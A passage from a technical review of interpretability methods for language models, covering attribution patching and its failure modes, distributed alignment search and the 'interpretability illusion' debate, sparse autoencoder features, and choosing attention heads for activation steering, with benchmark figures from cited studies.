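In every case, at least three of the top five components were MLP blocks, whereas Sun and colleagues' activation patching had picked out attention heads. The comparison favors MLP blocks because each contains thousands of neurons and is compared with single heads. Still, the result suggests that the division of labor in instruction following may not apply to every learned skill. Much of the improvement came from learning when to stop. The token that ends an answer accounted for 89 percent of the improvement on general knowledge and 60 to 63 percent on biomedicine, but only 6 percent on math, where the new behavior was also the least concentrated.

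Asiaee also found that the best places to patch were not clearly the best places to train. He trained small add-on weight updates in blocks chosen by their heads' patching scores. On math, the average loss was 1.310 for these blocks, 1.278 for randomly chosen blocks, and 1.227 when the same number of trainable weights was spread over all blocks. On the other two subjects, the chosen blocks did best, but by less than the variation between training runs. This was not the strongest test of localization, because he chose blocks by their heads' scores even though MLP blocks had scored highest. The result is still consistent with Sun and colleagues' distinction between components that carry a behavior and weights that implement it.

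### Estimating effects with gradients

Testing every connection exactly is rarely practical. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses a graph of Llama 3.2 3B to trace how a steering vector's influence spreads. The graph leaves out everything before the steered layer but still has 124,441 edges, each connecting one component's output to another's input. Patching each edge separately on 50 prompt pairs would take about 6.2 million runs.

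*Attribution patching* replaces these runs with an estimate. Let s(a) be the score of the run that receives the patch, as a function of one component's activation a, with all later components recomputing. Let a′ be the activation to patch in. If s is smooth, a first-order approximation gives

s(a′) ≈ s(a) + ∇s(a) · (a′ − a)

so the estimated effect of the patch is

∇s(a) · (a′ − a).

The gradient ∇s(a) lists how quickly the score changes with each number in the activation. If the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the patch changes the activation by (2, −1), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

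The saving comes from backpropagation, which computes the gradients for every component in one backward pass. For each prompt pair, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). One forward pass records a, the other records a′, and the backward pass starts from the run with a. Fifty prompt pairs therefore need 100 forward passes and 50 backward passes, however many components the model has. The gradient estimates the effect of denoising when taken on the prose prompt and of noising when taken on the verse prompt.

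Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. For an edge from u to v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input. Apart from normalization, v's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the same gradient can be used for every edge into v.

The estimate is exact if the score responds linearly to the activation. Otherwise, Asiaee's analysis bounds the error by

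½ × (largest curvature between a and a′) × ‖a′ − a‖²

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. With the curvature fixed, doubling the change in the activation quadruples the bound.

### Saturated attention and other failures

Softmax is a common source of error in attribution patching because it flattens out when one position gets nearly all of a head's attention. If a head attends to two words and the first word's score is 10 higher than the second's, the first word gets 99.995 percent of the attention, and small changes in the scores barely affect that share. A patch that changes the gap from 10 to −10 would move almost all of the attention to the second word. But attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting point, so it would estimate a shift of only 0.09 percentage points and nearly miss the head.

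*Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs. For an edge from u to v, the estimate with T steps is

(u′ − u) · (1/T) Σ ∇ᵥs(x + (i/T)(x′ − x)), for i = 1 to T

where x and x′ are the initial token vectors of the two prompts, and ∇ᵥs is the gradient with respect to v's input. If the gap in the attention example moves from 10 to −10 in five equal steps, the average gradient predicts a shift of 86 percentage points, close to the true value of almost 100. This version is called EAP-IG-inputs because it moves between the inputs of the two runs. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, moves between their activations one layer at a time, so its cost also grows with the number of layers.

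*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default. It also offers EAP-GP, which takes a different path between the two runs to avoid regions where the gradient is nearly zero. EAP-GP requires about twice as much computation for the same number of steps.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, addressed two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. The first occurs when attention is saturated. To correct for this, they recompute the softmax exactly when a patch alters a query or key, and use gradients only for the rest of the calculation. The second occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so that a small error in the gradient can hide a real effect. For this, they repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values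 of the resulting estimates. The revised method found important components more efficiently than the original, which had outperformed every other fast method they tested. They also show how to bound the probability that the method has still missed an important component.

The error bound suggests treating estimates for the first and last layers with caution. A change in the first layers passes through every later nonlinear step, and the gradient can change at each one. Fewer steps follow the last layers, but the final rescaling depends on the length of the whole stream, so a large patch there also changes how much every other component contributes. The score can also saturate. If the correct answer already has a probability near 0 or 1, the gradient of that probability is close to zero, which is another reason to use logit differences.

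Estimates can also vary with the prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team found edges with positive EAP-IG scores on some samples of a task and negative scores on others. Averaging can therefore give a score near zero to an edge that strongly helps on some prompts and hurts on others. The team recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and kept only edges whose sign was consistent. In Asiaee's experiments, rankings from exact patching agreed closely between two halves of the data (a correlation of 0.978 on Pythia-1.4B), but correlations between differently worded prompts ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Rewording the prompts is therefore a more demanding check than adding more prompts of the same kind.

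### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the two-name task, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks a model's edges or components. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking and plots their faithfulness against their size.

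It summarizes the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher when the circuit includes components that help the model give the right answer. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that make the right answer less likely may raise the circuit's performance above the full model's. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so it is lower when the circuit matches the full model more closely, including the effects of those opposing components. A perfect CMD is 0. CPR seems more relevant to adding a concept by steering, and CMD to explaining the mechanism.

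The table gives the CMD for some of the benchmark's tests. Lower is better, and a dash means the method was too slow to run.

| Method | Two names, GPT-2 small | Two names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Simple multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
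| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both measures in the original comparison, although plain EAP did better on the hard science questions. In the later shared task, three teams submitted eight new methods. The highest CPR scores came from combining several gradient methods with a slower one that learns which edges to keep. On the two-name task, this raised the CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen-2.5. The team that kept only edges with consistent signs usually had CMD scores within about 0.01 of the best, but its score of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B was much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. No method was best everywhere, and many of the differences between the top methods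 are small. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG from a method that doesn't use gradients.

Exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen-2.5. This can happen because the benchmark measures how well a set of edges works together, while exact patching measures each edge separately. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow.

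Whole-component rankings did poorly partly because the benchmark counts including a head as including every edge that leaves it, so a circuit made of heads quickly reaches the size limit. This matters less for steering, because adding a vector to a head's output affects all of those edges anyway. On the simple multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1 8B, whole-component rankings with integrated gradients had a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs, 1.87 against 1.05. The benchmark's ranking of methods for finding circuits therefore doesn't show which one best selects heads to steer.

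### Rechecking the top candidates

Gradient estimates are best used to make a shortlist. Sun and colleagues compared exact weight patching with a gradient estimate of the same effects in models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The two methods agreed on about two thirds of the top 20 heads, so someone who chose 20 heads to steer from the estimate alone would probably include six or seven that exact patching would not have chosen. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap fell from 80 percent in the smallest model to 49 percent in the largest. In the largest model, the exact search over neurons took more than 20 days of computing time, while the estimate took 28 seconds.

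Exact patching removes that error with little compute once the list is short. Testing 40 heads on 50 prompt pairs takes 2,000 runs, compared with 51,200 for all 1,024 heads. Patching only the shortlist can remove false candidates, but it can't recover a head that the estimate missed. Patching a random sample of low-ranked heads as well gives some idea of how many important ones the shortlist left out.

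The shortlisted components also need testing together, because their separate effects can count the same influence twice. Asiaee gives the example of a chain in which u passes its value to v, and v determines the score. If a patch raises both by 1, the score rises by 1. Patching either one alone also raises the score by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that connections (edges) leading into the same component can interact too. They trained a graph neural network, which combines information from connected edges, to find circuits in small models built with known circuits. In the median test case, it ranked a true circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 92.6 percent for a version that did not combine this information.

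The length of the shortlist can change the conclusion. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, looked for components that make code models prefer one programming language over another. They ranked components by ablation, kept the highest-ranked ones, extracted a circuit from them and compared its effect under patching with that of 30 random sets of the same size. The circuit beat the random sets in one of 15 combinations of model and language when they kept 12 components, and in six, including that one, when they kept 40. Someone who tried only the shorter list would probably have concluded that the preference was not localized.

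## Finding the concept inside a component: directions, subspaces and features

Exact patching can confirm that a shortlisted head matters, but it replaces the head's whole output. If that output carries both the request for verse and the topic of the question, the experimenter cannot tell which one changed the answer. Patching a whole head also doesn't supply a vector to steer with. Patching only part of the activation helps with both problems.

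### Patching along one direction

Let v be a direction of length 1. The source run supplies the patch and the base run receives it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write a patch along v as

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

This gives the base activation the source's projection onto v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

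Suppose an activation has two numbers, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) stands for verse, and the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), stands for the topic. The source prompt asks for verse about love and has the activation (7, 1). The base prompt asks for prose about tax and has the activation (−4, 3). Their projections onto v are 5 and 0, so the patch adds 5v = (3, 4) to the base activation, which becomes (−1, 7). The base activation's projection onto the topic direction is −5 before and after the patch, so the model should now write verse about tax. Patching the whole activation would also have copied the topic of love.

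If the patch works, it supports the claim that changing this one direction is enough to change the form of the answer. This is narrower than what patching the whole component supports, and it still depends on the topic direction being orthogonal to v.

For a subspace of several dimensions, let the columns of U be directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The patch is then

h_patched = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

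Patching along one direction is like steering with a coefficient equal to the difference between the two prompts' projections. Here the coefficient is 5, and it would be 0 if the projections were equal. The typical difference between the projections of verse and prose prompts is therefore a reasonable first coefficient to try.

### Distributed alignment search

A difference in means is one candidate for v. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction or subspace by testing how patches along it change the model's answers.

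They illustrate the need for it with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, mixes both inputs. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means yes. The inputs (0, 1) give the activation (−0.34, 0.94) and an output of −1.2, so the answer is no.

Suppose an experimenter wants to change only the first input to 1, using a source run with inputs (1, 1) and activation (0.60, 1.28). Patching the first neuron gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still no. Patching along (0.94, 0.34), the direction in which the first input moves the activation, gives (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, so the answer becomes yes. This direction carries the first input, which is spread across both neurons.

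In a real model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task, including an intermediate variable that the model may compute. In the John and Mary task, the variable could be whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. Choose a site in the model and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy.
3. Multiply the activations at that site by an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the axes but preserves lengths and angles.
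4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and let the model finish.
5. Make the same change to the variable in the algorithm and record the answer the algorithm gives.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the model more likely to give that answer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
7. Test the result on new pairs of prompts.

The training objective is to find the R that minimizes

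average over prompt pairs of −log P(algorithm's answer | base prompt, patched activation)

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesized variables were whether the first pair matches and whether the second does. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for these variables with up to 100 percent accuracy, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60 percent. In the third layer, DAS stayed near 50 percent, which is chance. The accuracy can therefore help choose a layer as well as a direction.

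A subspace with a perfect score may still hold the variable in a different form from the one the experimenter imagined. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a subspace for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with 100 percent accuracy. But a second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. Patching the subspace had replaced the words, and later layers could work out the relation from them.

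The original method also requires researchers to search manually for the number of dimensions in the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns that number together with the rotation.

If the learned subspace has one dimension, it gives the person steering a site and a direction v, but not the sign of v. Replacing v with −v leaves the patch formula unchanged, so they must compare projections onto v for verse and prose prompts to see which way to push. A subspace with several dimensions doesn't specify a vector. One option is to project the difference in means onto the subspace, which removes the part of that vector outside it.

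### Steering with a learned direction

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used DAS in *What's in a Name?* to study how language models react to invented drugs. They joined meaningless stems to real drug-name endings, as in "dimicillin", and asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct what each drug was. The model could choose the definition that fits the ending (an antibiotic, for "dimicillin"), "non-existent drug", or one of two unrelated definitions.

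One direction was trained at each of the 32 layers, in the residual stream at the last token of the drug's name. Each training pair combined a name the model treated as real with one it rejected. Both names had the same ending, so the drug class it suggests could not distinguish them, and the direction had to capture something closer to whether the model accepts the ending as evidence of a real drug.

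Patching worked best at layers 7 to 10, close to where patching the whole activation at that token had shown the ending's strongest effect. Mo and colleagues then steered at layer 8 on 150 new examples. At a strength of 5, pushing against acceptance changed 84 percent of the examples in which the model had strongly preferred the fitting definition. Pushing the other way changed 76 percent of those in which it had strongly preferred "non-existent drug". Layer 10 gave similar results.

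A random direction at layer 8 and a DAS direction from layer 23 both had almost no effect. By layer 23, the strongest patching effects had moved to the last token of the prompt, so the second control doesn't show that the layer is a poor site at every position. The most informative control was the average difference between accepted and rejected names at layer 8, computed from the same training pairs. It changed 30 percent of examples, compared with 76 percent for the learned direction. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the model's answers, whereas averaging uses only the activations. Any difference in length between the two vectors could also account for part of the gap.

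Ordinary patching along the direction changed the top answer in only 45 percent of cases at the best layers, so a steering strength of 5 probably pushes the activation further than the usual difference between an accepted name and a rejected one. The steering result therefore doesn't show that the direction controls acceptance as strongly in normal runs. Mo and colleagues also measured a choice among four options, which is easier to change than a whole written answer.

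### Patches that open a dormant route

A learned direction may change the answer without being what the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit is called *disconnected* because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is called *dormant* because it could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal.

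With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit, gives activations of (3, 2, 1) and the same output of 5. The disconnected first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant second unit. Patching either of these two units separately would leave the output at 1.

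Many dimensions of an MLP block's hidden activation are disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 small, the hidden activation has 3,072 numbers and the block's second matrix reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the John and Mary task, where earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the names, once in that block and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. In the table, a reduction of 100 percent means that the two names have become equally likely on average, and a larger reduction means that the wrong name has become more likely.

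| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect came from its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself, while the residual-stream direction had nearly the same effect without its disconnected part. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues used a looser definition there and counted a direction as disconnected if it did not affect the queries of the three name movers.

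Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP block really contains two subspaces for the names' position whose effects normally cancel, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers have written at that position must pass through it.

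They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that some edits to a model's weights are nearly equivalent to such patches. A successful edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact there.

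### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, these directions reflect how a network represents information. Activations can naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part.

They support this with the copying network. By their calculation, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves only 20 percent of its effect, so the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5. The test would reject the one direction that everyone agrees is real. However, this happens only if the remaining vector is left shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length restores the full output of 5. What remains of the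 illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the rescaled test cannot tell the two directions apart. This network has only one output number and is too simple to settle whether the test works in GPT-2.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed only about 4 percent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a large percentage reduction can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same result, so one that removes half of a substantial logit difference still matters. The reduction was not trivial in this case, because the average logit difference in their data was about 3.5, which makes the right name about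 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiment on facts because it trained each direction on a single pair. Training this way may have found directions that each produce only one answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

The two groups agree on the practical finding. Wu and colleagues' own search reached about 70 percent accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP block. Among the attention heads in layer 8, no single head gave accuracy above zero, and heads 6 and 10 together, which earlier work had identified as important, stayed below 20 percent. Accuracy became high only when the direction extended across many heads. Searching one head at a time would have missed this. The joint search also gives the person steering a piece of the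 vector for each head.

The illusion is a bigger problem for localization than for steering. When someone adds a multiple of an illusory vector, only its dormant part changes the output, so dropping the disconnected part would give the same effect with a smaller edit. The steering may work well, but that doesn't show that the model normally uses that site.

### Why the map has to be simple

DAS is limited to rotations, so it can find only linear subspaces. If a model represents some concepts nonlinearly, a more flexible map might find what DAS misses. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm for the task it solves, which makes the test meaningless.

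The proof requires that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each possible answer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Each activation then uniquely identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can itself compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose an activation that makes the network output that answer.

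This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues applied nonlinear maps to Pythia language models on a version of the task with two names. A sufficiently complex map reached 100 percent accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, so their accuracy reflected what the model had learned.

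Flexible maps can also hide differences between sites. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, linear maps again worked much better in the first layer than in the third. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so their results gave no reason to prefer one layer over another.

Linear maps reduce this risk but don't remove it. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on random networks. It did no better than guessing in small ones, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights is therefore a useful control. If the search scores nearly as well on the copy, its score on the trained model is weak evidence about what that model learned.

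### Activations the model never produces

Even a linear patch can create an activation that no prompt would produce. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching coordinates eventually produces such points unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. In the paper's language model experiments, edits with mean differences and with Boundless DAS both moved activations away from their natural distribution.

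Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active, and otherwise to class B. Natural examples of class A activate only the first or second unit. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one of the class B examples changes the prediction to A, but only by activating the third unit. The experiment appears to confirm that the direction represents the class, although natural examples never reach class A through the third unit.

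This edit is identical to steering with a difference in means at a coefficient of 1, so steering can work through such routes too. That may be acceptable if the output is right, but it makes the effect of steering harder to predict. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces class A in some contexts and a third class in others, including contexts that would not normally lead to that class.

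To keep patched activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training based on the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, directions trained only with a version of this penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that bringing patched activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of hidden routes but cannot rule them out.

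### Features from sparse autoencoders

DAS needs a hypothesis and a difference in means needs labeled examples, so both require someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from a model's activations without labels. In Marks, Rager and colleagues' *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), it breaks an activation into

h = f₁(h)v₁ + f₂(h)v₂ + … + b + ε(h)

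Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and fᵢ(h) is a non-negative number that measures how active the feature is. The vector b is the same for every activation, and ε(h) is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training keeps this error small while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The SAE can have many more features than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many for Pythia-70M and 8 times as many for Gemma-2-2B.

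*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats SAE features and DAS subspaces as two kinds of feature spread across overlapping sets of neurons. An experimenter can therefore patch a feature's activity fᵢ in the same way as a head's output.

Marks and colleagues did this for prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", measuring the difference in log-probability between the singular and plural verbs. There were too many features to patch one at a time, so they estimated each feature's indirect effect with gradients and kept the features whose effects were above a threshold. One gradient method, attribution patching, was accurate except in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where its estimates were too low. Integrated gradients corrected much of this error.

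The resulting circuits were much smaller than circuits of neurons. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. This comparison favors the SAEs because each error term can hold many dimensions of information. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, performance dropped sharply, so the features missed much of what the model uses. They also excluded the first third of each circuit from the test, since early components mostly respond to particular words.

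For each feature, an SAE provides a vector to add to the model's activations and a record of how active the feature normally is, which helps in choosing a coefficient. People usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that the features that respond to a concept often differ from those that produce it when amplified. The paper calls the first kind input features and the second kind output features.

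Circuits for subject-verb agreement suggest why a feature that detects a concept may not be one that makes the model express it. Some features in these circuits detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others, mostly in later layers, promote the matching form of the verb. Likewise, a feature that responds to the word "verse" in an instruction may have little to do with writing in lines and rhymes. Amplifying it could make the model talk about poetry in ordinary prose.

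A high indirect effect is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature influences the output. But, as with heads, a feature that does well under patching may behave differently under strong steering, especially on prompts where the features that normally accompany it are inactive. Before choosing a feature, the person steering should therefore amplify each top candidate on ordinary prompts and check whether the model writes in verse.

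## Choosing attention heads to steer

After ranking the attention heads, the person steering still has to decide how many of the top heads to use, what to add and how strongly. Three published methods differ in these decisions and in how they score heads. One scores them by the accuracy of a probe, another by the effect of a patch on the next word, and the newest by the effect of a patch on a whole reply.

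### Ranking heads by probe accuracy

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B repeat fewer common misconceptions. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly. Probes identified true answers about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave them, so Li and colleagues developed a five-step method to make the model use the information the probes detected.

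1. Join each question to a true or a false answer, run the model on the pair and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head with four fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction θ from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along θ.
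5. While the model writes, shift the output z of each chosen head at every new token:

z ← z + ασθ

Multiplying by σ shifts activations further in heads where they normally vary more, so a single α can work for all the heads. The best probe, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3 percent accuracy, while probes on many other heads did no better than chance. After a search over K and α, Li and colleagues chose to steer 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.

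The benchmark's main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Steering raised this score from 30.5 to 42.3 percent in LLaMA-7B and from 32.5 to 65.1 percent in Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA. The probes were more useful for choosing heads than for supplying the steering vector. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along the probes' weights instead of the difference in means, it scored 34.8 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for random directions.

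They also tested whether choosing heads helped. Steering every head gave 35.4 percent at its best strength, well below the 42.3 percent for the chosen heads. This shows that a strong push on a few heads can beat a weak push on all of them. But the comparison did not include 48 heads picked at random, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from using probes to choose the heads. Picking the same number of individual activation values, regardless of which head they came from, gave 39.2 percent and badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text.

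With 5 percent of the benchmark's questions to learn from, steering scored 43.5 percent and putting examples in the prompt scored 49.5 percent. Doing both scored 51.4 percent.

*CausalDetox*, a later paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues, uses inference-time intervention to make a model's text less toxic, but replaces the original method of ranking heads. It chooses which heads to edit by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that an outcome would occur with a given cause and would not occur without it.

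### Function vectors

A language model can often infer a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should continue with "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry information about the task to the position where the answer begins.

1. Collect prompts with examples of one task that the model completes correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
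2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the examples no longer show a consistent task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat for every head, average over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the kept heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.

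If z̄(h, t) is the average output of head h on task t, and A is the set of kept heads, then

effect(h) = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, h set to z̄(h, t)) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

v(t) = Σ z̄(h, t), for h in A

Steering adds the vector v(t) to the last token's residual stream at one layer. Todd and colleagues selected 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, and added the vector about a third of the way through the model's layers.

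Inference-time intervention edits the chosen heads themselves, whereas a function vector is built from their outputs and added to the residual stream, where it is available to every later component. Locating the heads therefore determines what to add, but finding the layer at which to add it requires a separate search.

Averaging over tasks in step 4 also favors heads that matter for many tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same score, averaged over 37 tasks. A head that matters only for antonyms could rank low in such an average. To steer a single concept, it may be better to measure each head's effect on that concept alone.

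On six tasks, including antonyms and translation into French, GPT-J answered 5.5 percent of questions correctly without examples, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 percent. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave only 9.5 percent, which is good evidence that selecting heads removed a lot of interfering material. With the function vector, Llama 2 70B went from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, raising the share of the time GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym from 1.5 to 55.2 percent.

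### How function vectors did on other models

Todd and colleagues tested five models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Across 11 tasks, they compared a model's accuracy under steering, with no examples in the prompt, to its accuracy with five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which steering recovered at least part of the five-example accuracy.

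| Method | Recovered 50% | Recovered 75% | Recovered 90% | Recovered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings used a coefficient of 1, with 2 or 16 heads in models of up to 14 billion parameters and 2 or 64 heads in larger ones. The search covered up to 1,024 heads and coefficients from 0.5 to 64. All three rows use the best layer for each combination. The figures from the search are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result on the same 50 test words. Even so, almost half of the combinations fell short of 90 percent.

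A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, recorded on a prompt with examples and substituted into a prompt without them, so it involves no choice of heads. Function vectors, which use only a few heads, did worse than task vectors when function vectors had their default settings, and did better only after a search for the right number of heads and the right strength.

Some tasks needed many heads. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the function vector for naming countries' capitals had little effect with fewer than 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translating from English into other languages also tended to need 64 heads or more, while translating into English worked with fewer. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that a few heads do not always carry the task. It could also mean that the ranking put some important heads too low, so that only a longer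 list would include them.

### Heads that carry the format along with the concept

A function vector is an average over prompts for a task, with nothing subtracted, so it can include anything those prompts share. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the vector depends on the prompts' format. They wrote each of seven relations, such as antonym and cause, as an open-ended list of examples in English, a similar list in French or Spanish, and a multiple-choice question. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple choice.

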